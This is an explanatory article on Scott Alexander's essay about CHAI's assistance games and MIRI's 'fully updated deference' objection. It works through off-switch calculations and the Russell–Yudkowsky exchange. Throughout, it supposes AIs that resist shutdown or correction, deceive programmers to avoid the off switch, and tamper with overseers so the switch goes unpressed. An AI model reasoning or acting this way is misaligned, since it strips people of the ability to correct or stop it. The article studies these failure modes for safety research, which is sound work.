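# Scott Alexander on assistance games and the problem of fully updated deference

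## The essay and the ideas it starts from

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* is an essay on AI safety by the American psychiatrist and blogger who writes as Scott Alexander, published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 3 October 2022. It discusses a proposed design for advanced AI in which the AI's job is to do what a human wants. The AI starts out unsure what that is and finds out by watching and asking. Researchers disagree about whether such an AI would let people switch it off.

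Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the design would work. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there and worked out the design with his colleagues. Eliezer Yudkowsky disagrees. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. MIRI had published a dense technical article, "Problem of fully updated deference", to persuade CHAI that the design would fail. Alexander says he struggled with the article for a long time, and he wrote the essay to put its argument into ordinary language.

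The essay is part of the series "Machine Alignment Monday". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. An earlier instalment, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), dealt with language models that repeat popular superstitions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The October essay has seven parts. The first six explain the dispute, and the last prints replies from Russell and Yudkowsky. Alexander declines to judge between them.

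### Why a fixed goal makes an AI hard to correct

Both camps describe an AI as an agent with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. For each action it could take, the agent multiplies the score of each possible outcome by the chance of that outcome and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total.

Alexander imagines an AI whose utility function counts only paperclips. Its makers later decide they want staples instead. If the AI lets them reprogram it, the world will end up with fewer paperclips, so it won't cooperate.

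The point applies to many goals besides making paperclips. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper from MIRI, considers an agent that maximises some function U while its programmers meant it to maximise a different one, U*. Even if the agent can work out what they meant, it won't favour a change to U*, because it compares its options using U, and the change would score badly by that measure. Shutdown raises the same difficulty. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's version of it, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Having a task is enough to give the robot a reason to avoid the switch, even if it has no survival instinct.

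Soares and colleagues tried giving the agent points for shutting down when someone presses the button, but it is hard to set the right number of points. To illustrate their result, suppose an agent expects 100 points from its ordinary work and 20 from a shutdown, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. If it leaves the programmers alone, it can expect 60 points on average. If it diverts 10 points' worth of effort from its work to deceiving them, and this cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, it can expect 83, so it deceives them.

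Raising the reward for shutdown reverses the problem. If a shutdown earns 200 points, the agent can expect 150 points if it leaves the programmers alone, but 189 if it spends 10 points to alarm them so that they press the button nine times in ten. An agent like this might do harm on purpose to get itself shut down. If a shutdown earns 100 points, the same as the work, the agent gains nothing from either trick. But it is then merely indifferent to the button, and Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their conditions, one of which was that any new AI the agent built should obey the button too.

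### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Alexander sees two ways for alignment to succeed. People could build what he calls a "sovereign", an AI so good that nobody would ever want to stop it. Or they could build what he calls a "corrigible" AI, which they can stop and redirect when it goes wrong.

A sovereign treats a command as information about what the speaker wants, and acts on that information rather than simply obeying. If someone tried to destroy it, it would submit only if the best version of that person wanted this, and in that case it would have destroyed itself before anyone asked. Its safety therefore depends entirely on its goals being right, because nobody can veto what it does.

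Alexander thinks nobody can realistically expect to get a sovereign on the first try, or even the thousandth, though he gives little argument for this. Yudkowsky had given a reason a few months earlier in *AGI Ruin*, a list of obstacles to safe AI on MIRI's website that divides the field in the same way. He wrote that what people really value is too strange and complicated for anyone to teach to a machine at the first attempt. He included indirect methods in this, and considered the data, the learning procedure and the thing to be learned all out of reach. He was only slightly less gloomy about corrigible AI.

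That leaves the corrigible kind as the more modest aim. Alexander describes an AI with a sort of humility, which checks before doing anything drastic and lets people reprogram or destroy it because it understands that it is probably flawed and that the next attempt will be better. After perhaps 10,000 such attempts, its makers might arrive at a sovereign. Soares and colleagues define a corrigible agent as one that at least tolerates correction and preferably helps with it. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures or reports them, and it makes sure that its programmers can still correct it after it has changed itself or built other AIs. An AI could pass the simplest test, stopping when someone presses the button, and still fail every other part of this definition.

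### The envelope in the safe deposit box

CHAI proposes making the AI uncertain about its goal. Alexander illustrates this with a woman who writes down her utility function, seals it in an envelope and puts the envelope in a safe deposit box. She tells the AI to maximise whatever the paper inside describes, but she won't let it look. The AI guesses that the paper probably describes paperclips, and it makes some. It stops when she tells it that the guess is wrong, and makes staples once she tells it that the paper describes staples.

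The paperclip maximiser resisted this same change of mind because a request for staples threatened its score. The AI with the envelope treats the request as information about how to score well. Its instruction is still to maximise whatever is in the envelope, and her words change only its guess about what that is. Alexander calls this the "moral uncertainty" approach.

The envelope story oversimplifies by assuming that someone has written down a finished utility function and can read it out. Real people can't write theirs down, which is why the problem arose in the first place. CHAI therefore proposes that the AI maximise what Alexander calls "the hidden utility function in your brain", and infer it from what the person does.

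### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is the tool for this job. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which is a utility function whose value is given at each step, and the machine learns behaviour that gets a high reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the inverse version, which Andrew Ng and Russell set out in 2000, as the same problem in reverse. The machine observes behaviour and infers the reward behind it.

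Alexander's example is a radio-controlled helicopter. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, got one to flip, roll, and fly two kinds of "funnel", a fast circle with the helicopter steeply tilted. In Alexander's summary, the researchers built a model of flight with some unknown quantities, had a skilled pilot fly the helicopter, and used inverse reinforcement learning to fill in the unknowns.

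Inverse reinforcement learning was only part of the project. Abbeel and colleagues used ordinary regression on flight data to estimate how the helicopter responds to its controls. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much weight the pilot gave to 24 features of the flight, such as holding position and keeping the controls steady. The inferred weights were often unsafe to fly, so the researchers chose the weights by hand, comparing the machine's flying with the pilot's and adjusting the weights of whichever features differed most. The result was excellent. In one funnel, the helicopter flew twelve circuits with an accuracy that expert pilots can keep up for one or two. But the project involved one pilot and a narrow, well-measured task, and people had to overrule what the algorithm had inferred.

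### The assistance game

Knowing what a person wants doesn't settle what a machine should do about it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that people like coffee. The robot should want the person to have coffee, not want coffee for itself. They proposed a model that researchers now usually call an assistance game, in which the robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward. The robot gets better at this as it learns what that reward is.

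Alexander illustrates assistance games with a babysitting robot programmed to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire. The mother barricades the door and screams at the robot not to go, and the children struggle to get away, but the robot keeps following its program. Alexander admits that nobody would build such a robot, but the example shows how a fixed instruction can ignore evidence of what the mother wants. In an assistance game, the robot's instruction is to maximise the mother's utility function, and her behaviour at the door is evidence about it. The robot had thought she wanted the children to go, but now it suspects that she doesn't, so it stays at home.

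Suppose, for illustration, that the robot's prior, or starting probability, that she wants the trip is 95 per cent. Suppose also that a mother who wants the trip would block the door like this one time in a thousand, and a mother who doesn't would do so half the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then lowers the robot's confidence to under 4 per cent.

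The formal version has two players, a human and a robot. At the start, a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants, is drawn at random. The human sees θ and the robot does not, but both know the prior probability of each value. At every step both players observe the state s and choose actions, a_H for the human and a_R for the robot, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Each tries to maximize the total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Both get more reward if the human teaches and the robot learns, so neither has to be told to do so. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that because both players know the prior, the human can work out what the robot currently believes and choose actions with that in mind.

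Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use their own office-supplies example to show why teaching matters. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human very slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. If the human does this and the robot takes it as the human's best solo effort, the robot learns only that θ is above one half. Its expected value for θ becomes 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the reward for those two items is 1.00, which is 0.04 less, but the robot infers that θ is near one half and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary inverse reinforcement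 learning assumes that the human is just doing the task well, so it doesn't account for a human who gives up some reward to teach the robot.

Russell and others are still working on the theory. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a version with many rounds, in which the human's wishes may change between rounds. They give the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee. Over time, the human and the machine together earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a prescribed learning procedure, which real people don't do.

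### When the AI has the wrong picture

The babysitting robot read the mother correctly because its builders had given it sensible figures for how mothers behave. With bad figures, it could have done the same arithmetic and sent the children to the park. Alexander doubts that anyone knows the right figures for human beings in general. He regards utility functions as a useful fiction from economics and doesn't think people really have them. He had spent the day writing and rewriting his essay, and an AI that inferred his goals from his behavior might conclude that what he wants from life is to write and delete essays while frowning at a keyboard. If it looked at the reward signals in his brain instead, it might decide that he wanted heroin. People also want things without wanting the consequences, and they want different things on different days.

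So whoever builds the AI must choose a rule for inferring what people want from how they behave, which Alexander calls a meta-rule. An assistance game spares the builders from writing down what people want, but they must still write the meta-rule and get it right the first time. MIRI also doubts, more fundamentally, whether anyone knows how to give a modern AI such a goal, since developers train these systems by rewarding good outputs and do not write concepts into them. Alexander grants for the sake of argument that developers could give an AI this goal.

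He also assumes that the first meta-rule would be at least slightly wrong. An AI that followed it faithfully would learn from people but form a mistaken idea of what they wanted. At some point its makers would notice and try to switch it off, and the question is whether it would let them.

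## The mathematical case for deferring and the case against it

CHAI's case that the AI would defer rests on the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot faces a human who can press its off switch. The robot moves first and has three options. It can take an action, such as booking her a hotel, without giving her a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling the switch. It can announce the action and wait, in which case she either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off.

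The action is worth some amount U to the human, which may be negative, and a robot that is off is worth zero. As in any assistance game, the two share a payoff, and she knows U while the robot has only a prior over it. If the robot acts, its expected payoff is the average of U over that prior. If it asks, it gets U when she allows the action and zero when she doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the amount by which the expected payoff from asking exceeds the better of the payoffs from acting and switching itself off. When Δ is above zero, the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

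Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks, a human who knows what she wants allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Δ is 8 − 4 = 4, so the robot asks.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this, assuming a rational human who allows the action exactly when U is zero or more. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might help her and might also harm her. The robot learns from her veto and loses nothing by it, because she vetoes the action only when it would have been bad. Asking beats acting by the harm that her vetoes prevent (4 in the example), and beats switching off by the good that she allows (8). Δ is the smaller of these two margins.

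The robot can be very confident and still prefer to ask, though the advantage of asking is smaller. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a robot, Rob, that thinks a hotel is worth anything from −10 to 90 to a woman named Alice, with every value equally likely, so Rob is 90 per cent sure that she wants it. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5.

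The case for deferring also depends on the human pressing the switch for reasons related to U. If the switch in the first example went off at random one time in five, a shutdown would carry no information about U. Waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

### When the human makes mistakes

A robot with no doubt has no incentive to defer. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, a rational human will always allow it, so asking and acting are both worth 10. The robot then has no reason to disable the switch or to keep it. If it also thinks that the human will wrongly veto the action 5 per cent of the time, asking is worth only 9.5, so it acts without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is sure it knows the human's utility will wait for her only if she is perfectly rational. *Human Control* (2023)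 needs a similar condition. It proves that an AI in an assistance game shuts down properly if, among other things, people never ask it to shut down unnecessarily.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 0 she makes no mistakes, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin toss. In the example with +10 and −20, a human with β = 5 allows the good action 88 per cent of the time and the bad one 2 per cent of the time. Asking is then worth about 7.0, compared with 4 for acting. At β = 20 she allows the good action 62 per cent of the time and the bad one 27 per cent. Asking is then worth about 3.9, slightly less than acting, so the robot acts without asking her.

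They also derive an exact formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that she allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of her judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot will keep its off-switch with an imperfectly rational human only if it is uncertain.

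Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge. But the formula uses the robot's own beliefs as inputs, so a robot that wrongly rated a competent adult as no better a judge than a toddler would ignore her too.

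Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, a robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

Even a small chance that the human's answer is misleading can make deferring the worse choice. In the hotel case, Neth supposes that Alice's answer might mislead Rob, perhaps because she is lying or deceiving herself. Once the probability of this exceeds about 1.2 per cent, Rob books without asking. At 2 per cent, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Listening to her answer and then deciding for itself would be worth 40 to Rob, because it would book regardless of what she said. Deferring therefore differs from learning, because handing over the decision can worsen an agent's prospects,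 while free information can't if the agent maximises expected utility and is sure it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### Three theories and five options

Alexander puts CHAI's argument in terms of office supplies. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an AI has three theories, which it considers equally likely. Humans want blue paperclips, or red paperclips, or yellow staples. It tries the first theory and starts on blue paperclips, whereupon its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch. The AI takes this as strong evidence against blue paperclips, and it has five options:

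1. keep making blue paperclips anyway
2. switch to red paperclips
3. switch to yellow staples
4. make half of each
5. let the programmer turn it off, and leave people to pursue what they want

The first option is silly. If the red-paperclip theory gives no value to yellow staples and vice versa, the second and third each have an even chance of being completely wrong. The fourth is sure to earn half of the maximum. The fifth can beat them all, because people know what they want and will pursue that rather than a guess or a mixture. For this to work, Alexander says, what people would do has to be at least "50% correlated" with the AI's true utility function. In real life there might be a million theories to choose between, in which case he says 0.001 per cent would be enough.

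MIRI had set out the same argument more exactly, before rejecting it, in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, the article that Alexander was trying to explain. (Arbital was a website for explanatory articles.) Call the two surviving theories U₂ and U₃. Let c be the best compromise that the AI can achieve between them. Let v₂ be the outcome that people would bring about by themselves if U₂ were true, and v₃ the outcome if U₃ were true. The AI prefers shutdown to the compromise when

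½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

The left side is the average score of the compromise. The right side is the average score of what people would do if the AI did not intervene. Neither side is a correlation. People could share the AI's goal exactly but be too weak to achieve much of it, which would make the right side small. Or their goal could agree with the AI's about everyday outcomes but differ at the extremes, where a powerful AI would be working.

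The inequality also shows that the argument depends heavily on the theories conflicting. With a million equally likely theories that have nothing in common, an even split achieves a millionth of the maximum, which is even less than Alexander's 0.001 per cent. But if some mixture does fairly well by most of the theories, people have to do better than that mixture, and adding more theories needn't make this any easier. MIRI warns that if the only possibilities are paperclips and staples, a universe filled half with each will probably score better than anything people would plausibly do with it. This applies to Alexander's own example, since nobody who regained control of the future would fill half of it with red paperclips. Read literally, the AI in the example should therefore choose the fourth option over the fifth. Shutdown is the better choice only if the AI has many dissimilar theories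 and expects people to do well by whichever one is true.

### The sixth option

MIRI objects that the list omits an option. The AI could refuse to be turned off, keep learning until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory. Shutdown looked good because people had information that the AI lacked. If the AI can get that information and remain in charge, it no longer needs people to act on it.

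Suppose the AI could score at most 100 if it knew its goal, while guessing now scores 50 and shutdown scores 70. Without a sixth option, the AI lets people turn it off. Now suppose the sixth option is to resist shutdown and learn everything it needs, losing 5 points to the struggle and the delay. Resisting scores 95, so the AI resists.

Shutdown would still be the better choice for the AI if resisting took away more than 30 points, or if people could reach more than 95 without the AI. It would also be better if the AI had less than a 75 per cent chance of resisting successfully, assuming a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. A weak AI might well meet one of these conditions, but MIRI's argument is about AIs so capable that none of them is likely to hold.

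Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed the gap themselves. In their game, the robot learns about U only from the human's decision about the switch. They write in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information might have a reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

Alexander opens his essay with a comic dialogue that condenses the objection. People have built an AI that partly cares about what they want. It plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. When they try to shut it down, it prepares to fight. They argue that if it carries on, it will never be sure it picked the right colour, but if it lets them shut it off, they will fill the universe with good and beautiful things, many of them in their favourite colour. Since it cares more about the colour than about the paperclips, they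 say, it should accept by its own standards. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. They tell it red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

Their argument was sound as long as the AI couldn't ask for the fact they were using as leverage. It failed because the AI could get that fact with a single question, and it sincerely wanted to know.

The AI assigns all the scores itself, so resistance beats deference by 95 to 70 whether its final goal is good or terrible. An AI that would end up with a perfect understanding of human wishes would score resistance at 95, and so would the one that would end up with red paperclips as its goal. Both would do the arithmetic correctly, so the second AI could not tell from the calculation that people need to stop it.

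Alexander adds that the same considerations apply if the AI's final goal is only 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent different from what people want, but he concludes this too quickly. MIRI allows that a small difference may cause no conflict, because the AI may lose more by fighting than by letting people have their way. If people could reach 98 by the AI's standard, it would be foolish for the AI to lose 5 points in a fight to reach 100. But this depends on how much people could achieve without the AI as well as on how close the two goals are. An AI that could achieve far more than people could might still gain more than it lost by fighting.

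The AI can start to resist before it has finished learning. MIRI argues that if outsiders can predict that an AI will eventually want to run things without human interference, a sufficiently capable AI can predict this too, and will take it into account from the start. MIRI concludes that such an AI would be no easier to correct than one whose final goal had been fixed all along. This is right about the off switch, because the AI already knows it will want to be running when it learns the favourite colour. It is not right about everything the AI does, since until then the AI still has a reason to wait and to ask.

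### Attempts to rescue deference

The Arbital article considers several repairs and rejects each one. The sixth option is worth taking only if the AI can learn more, so one proposed repair is to build an AI that believes no observation could tell it whether U₂ or U₃ is true. But the AI favored shutdown because it expected people to act differently depending on whether U₂ or U₃ was true, and an AI that expects this can learn which is true by watching them.

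The AI might believe that people would behave the same way under either theory, so that watching them would teach it nothing. It would then want to defer to them only if their behaviour was reasonably good by both theories. Suppose their behaviour would score 60 by either one. The AI then only has to find a compromise that scores more than 60 by both, and an AI that is better than people at finding such compromises can probably do so. The "probably" is MIRI's, and the article doesn't prove this step.

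In the last version, the AI's uncertainty about its goal has nothing to do with human behaviour, and no evidence could settle it. The AI has no reason to defer to people, because they know no more about its goal than it does. Eventually it will conclude that it has learned all it can, weight each remaining theory by its probability, and maximise the average. An AI split evenly between paperclips and staples would permanently value each paperclip or staple at half a point. That is a fixed utility function, and the AI will protect it as the original paperclip maximiser protected its own.

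If people try to edit the meta-rule instead of the goal, they meet the same difficulty, because the AI judges the proposed rule by where its present rule is leading and will resist a change that leads elsewhere. If its builders had a meta-rule that reliably led to what people want, they could let the AI learn and act freely as a sovereign, and would not need the switch.

People think the AI's reasoning will go wrong even after it has seen all the evidence, including the evidence that they think so. MIRI wants the AI to share this belief, which is stranger than ordinary uncertainty, but can't say how to make it do so. If the AI sees people moving towards the button, it will revise its view of what they want and then trust the revised view. The article compares the problem to "Death in Damascus", a puzzle from decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will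 die in whichever of two cities he chooses. An AI that accepted shutdown for the right reason would likewise have to expect any conclusion it reached to be wrong, except the conclusion that it should shut down. MIRI offers this as a direction for research.

### What the theorem assumes about the veto

Theorem 1 and the sixth option are compatible, although they seem to contradict each other. In the off-switch game, the human consults U when she decides whether to press the switch, and the robot tries to maximise the same U. A rational human's veto is therefore always correct by the robot's own standard. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) puts it, being switched off is evidence that continuing was bad "by the agent's own lights". MIRI's AI instead pursues whatever its meta-rule leads to, while the human who reaches for the switch consults what she really wants, and the two can differ.

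*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017), a paper that MIRI funded, describes a game in which a programming error can make an AI ignore a human's instructions. A safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. She knows which, while the AI knows only the odds, which it has right. But there is a one in ten chance that the AI's builders made a sign error, so that it values the risky action at +54 in the bad case. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever she tells it, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. The error and the bad case coincide 5 per cent of the time. This lowers her average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases together can add to it.

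Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it. Carey shows that if the builders hard-code obedience to the command, the game becomes worth playing, with an average reward of 0.9. But this fails if the faulty AI can avoid the point at which the command applies, because it will then do so. The AI in this game is uncertain about what the human wants and treats her instructions as evidence, as CHAI recommends, but it isn't uncertain about the thing its builders got wrong.

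The sixth option can be treated as the action that the robot announces in the off-switch game. The AI estimates that this option is worth 95 and shutdown 70. If the theorem's assumption holds, the human will veto the plan only if it is really worse than shutdown by the AI's own standard, so the AI loses nothing by asking her first. Russell gave Alexander much the same answer. In MIRI's case, the AI expects her to veto a plan that it has good reason, by its own standard, to prefer, so it expects 70 if it asks and 95 if it resists.

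## What Russell, Yudkowsky, CHAI researchers and readers argued

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* ends with a written exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Alexander had hoped for a debate and calls the one he got "pretty short". The two discuss whether anyone can build an AI that plays an assistance game, whether having an AI learn human values is real progress, and whether such an AI would let people switch it off. CHAI researchers and readers of the blog argued over the same points.

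### Can anyone build it?

MIRI has doubts because developers don't write goals into modern AI. They train it by gradient descent, scoring what it does and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve the score. Yudkowsky's example is the goal of making staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. An AI with this goal would go outside, see white snow and make paperclips from then on. This is about the simplest case of an AI that is unsure of its goal and finds out by looking, and he says nobody knows how to give an AI even this goal.

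Russell replied that this is true only of deep learning, the training of large neural networks by gradient descent. Programmers wrote older systems rule by rule, and future AIs might combine the two methods, perhaps because their makers want more control over the goal. He pointed out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's champion Go and chess program, is an old-fashioned tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves. A neural network helps it judge positions, but programmers wrote the search and set winning as the goal.

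Yudkowsky granted that developers can train powerful systems that seem to pursue simple goals in artificial worlds. But he said the method would still have to keep working in a general intelligence that could build other AIs, and developers would have to make a goal refer to things in the world, not only to the data the AI receives. They can write a goal about the picture from a webcam, but they don't know how to write one about the paperclips in front of it. Yudkowsky thinks that having human judges say what counts as a paperclip might work if the AI couldn't fool or hurt the judges, needed few enough examples, and later met situations much like those in training.

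Russell's example of AlphaZero answers the claim that nobody can write goals into an AI, because it shows that programmers can build a capable system around a goal they have written themselves. But it doesn't show that they can write the goal an assistance game needs. The rules of Go define a win completely, while an assistance game needs a goal that refers to what a person wants, which is harder to specify than a paperclip.

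Rohin Shah, who did his PhD at CHAI and went on to work on AI safety at DeepMind, admires assistance games as a framework but chose not to work on them. In an online discussion that began in June 2022, he described deep learning as a search through possible programs for one that scores well, with the intelligence in the program that the search finds. To get the safety that CHAI wants, that program would have to be unsure what people want and learn this by watching them. But developers can only constrain how it behaves on the training examples. Many programs would behave the same way there, and only some would reason like an assistant. Shah said he would be much keener on the approach if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

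He later distinguished what an AI should do from how to make it do that. Assistance games are a theory of what it should do, so developers can use deep learning to train an AI to play them, as *AssistanceZero* (2025) did. It is therefore too strong to say that nobody knows how to do assistance games at all. Shah's worry remains, because a network can play the game well in training without having the goal its makers intended.

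### Does learning values only move the problem?

The builders need a meta-rule for deciding which of a person's conflicting wishes count. Alexander writes that on his worst days he has wished the world didn't exist, and that he is glad no superintelligence was there to carry this out. He concludes that CHAI has only "kicked the can up a meta-level", since the builders still have to get this rule right.

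Russell thought Alexander's objection about moving the problem up a level missed the point. Suppose someone asks you to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number. If you write down a method for finding square roots and prove that it works, you have made real progress, although you could also describe that as moving the problem up a level. Russell said Alexander's argument would mean that computer science had never made any progress.

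Yudkowsky agreed that a rule that could learn everything people want is almost certainly far simpler than a full description of what they want, so looking for the rule is progress towards a sovereign. But he didn't think anyone knew such a rule, and he thought it might take more than twenty lines of code. He said that if anyone stated one in English, either it would be too vague to mean anything or he could show how it would kill them. He also denied that learning a goal from people makes an AI any easier to shut down if the goal turns out to be wrong.

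The square-root analogy is good, but it can also be used against Russell. A standard method for finding the square root of 2 starts with a guess, say 1, and averages it with 2 divided by the guess. This gives 1.5, and repeating the step gives 1.4167 and then 1.4142. A poor first guess adds only a few steps, much as a vague prior means only some extra learning for the AI in an assistance game. But if the programmer types 3 instead of 2 by mistake, the method settles just as smoothly on 1.732. Anyone can catch that error by squaring the answer. The closest equivalent for an AI's idea of what people want is to see how they react to what it is doing, and this check fails if the AI has learned to discount their reactions.

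One alignment researcher who discussed the problem with Russell got the impression that he accepts that inferring human preferences from behaviour may be hard in the limit, but hopes cognitive science can keep up with AI, so that at each stage people have a good enough theory of human behaviour for the AI they are building. The researcher found this mostly plausible as a stopgap for a brief period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. But if the theory falls behind, people will need a way to stop the AI.

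Alexander considers only one human, which he thinks is enough to show the problem. A reader objected that people hold opposing views on the things they care about most, such as equality of opportunity against equality of outcome, so an AI that enforced one set of values would be a power grab by its makers. Another answered that there are still outcomes nobody wants, such as an AI killing everyone. A third pointed to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. These are serious problems for anyone who wants a sovereign, but they matter less to the dispute about the off switch, which arises even if the AI serves only one person.

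### Would it let people switch it off?

Russell's main complaint was that MIRI had left out gradual learning. The AI starts with a weak prior over what people might want, and its beliefs converge slowly as evidence comes in. As long as it can learn more, it acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps watching. Once there was nothing left to learn, it might maximise average utility across the remaining theories of what people want.

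Yudkowsky replied that the AI stops learning when it expects no further evidence to be worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure of a theory, and acting on the right theory earns 100 points while acting on the wrong one earns none. Removing the last doubt is worth a tenth of a point, so if an enquiry would lose the AI more than that, it will act with the doubt unresolved. It can predict that it will reach this point, so it has a reason to protect itself beforehand.

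Russell also tried to fit MIRI's sixth option, in which the AI resists shutdown and keeps learning, into the off-switch game. He treated "do nothing, keep observing" as another action the AI could propose. He argued that people might have reasons to refuse, for instance if the AI was using up scarce resources or blocking a railway line, and that an AI unsure of their answer would ask. If observing were guaranteed to be harmless, he couldn't see a problem.

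But MIRI's AI observes people so that it can later act on what it learns, and a person who reaches for the off switch may not mind being observed but still fear what the AI will do next. Russell could answer that the AI would ask again before acting, but it would do so only while it still trusted a human veto.

Russell thought an AI would lose that trust only if its builders had made an absurd mistake. To become certain of a very bad goal, he said, the AI would need a prior that gave zero probability to everything except people wanting the universe covered in paperclips of one of three colours. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so this AI could not learn that people want something else.

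The danger remains even with a generous prior. Suppose the AI gives the true theory and a false one equal odds, and each human reaction it sees is twice as likely under the true theory. If its builders got this relationship backwards, the AI will count every reaction as two-to-one evidence for the false theory. After ten reactions, it will give the truth about one chance in a thousand, when it should be about 99.9 per cent sure of it. The builders could make the AI unsure about human behaviour as well, but then the same behaviour may fit several theories. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose, and the AI can't tell which by watching more games unless it assumes something about how well people pursue their aims.

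Russell also replied that if the prior ruled out what people really want but included a goal only 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had. He thought this was probably far better than they could manage by themselves and saw little to fear in it. Yudkowsky answered that the error would be much larger. He argued that any rule anyone knows how to state would leave the AI, once it had stopped learning, with a goal so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about.

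Russell's conclusion follows from his definition, because he measures the error by how much people lose. If people need a thousand things and an AI's list of them omits only breathable air, the list is 99.9 per cent right, but a powerful AI that traded the air for more of the other 999 would kill everyone. Neither man gave evidence about how large the error would be in practice.

### What readers made of the veto

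After rereading the off-switch paper, one reader agreed with Russell, under the paper's assumptions. If an AI took every veto as proof that the vetoed action was bad, the reader argued, it would lose nothing by deferring, even if its prior gave no weight to what its supervisor thinks best.

The same reader saw a drawback to this. If the supervisor vetoes a good plan because she has misunderstood it, the AI can't conclude that she made a mistake. It has to invent some condition under which the plan really is bad, which will probably mislead it in other cases. An AI that allowed for human error would learn better, but it would also have grounds for overruling her.

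Other readers questioned whether the veto would work. One suggested that an AI with no doubt about its plan would decide that it had hallucinated the veto. Another observed that accepting the rejection of one plan is a much smaller concession than accepting shutdown, because the AI would have to believe that nothing else it could do, including waiting quietly, would be better than being off. A third reader found the same distinction by introspection. If his help turned out to be unwelcome, he would gladly pause, watch and ask what had gone wrong, but he wouldn't agree to let the other person reprogram him.

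One reader argued more modestly that uncertainty might give an AI's makers time to test goals safely, even if it didn't guarantee a good one. If the AI took a month to become sure enough of a bad goal to fight for it, they could use that month to notice and switch it off. Someone replied that an AI still unsure of its goal can already see that staying on will probably help it achieve whatever the goal turns out to be. This is MIRI's argument again, and it is convincing for an AI capable enough to plan that far ahead and hide its intentions. With a weaker system, the makers might have the month and learn a good deal from it.

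Several readers asked why the builders couldn't make an AI value its off switch above everything else, as a chess program values its king above its other pieces. Others answered that someone would first have to define what counts as interfering with the switch. For example, an AI told to keep the switch within reach of three people might comply but tamper with their brains so that they never wanted to press it.

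### An assistant that nobody can switch off

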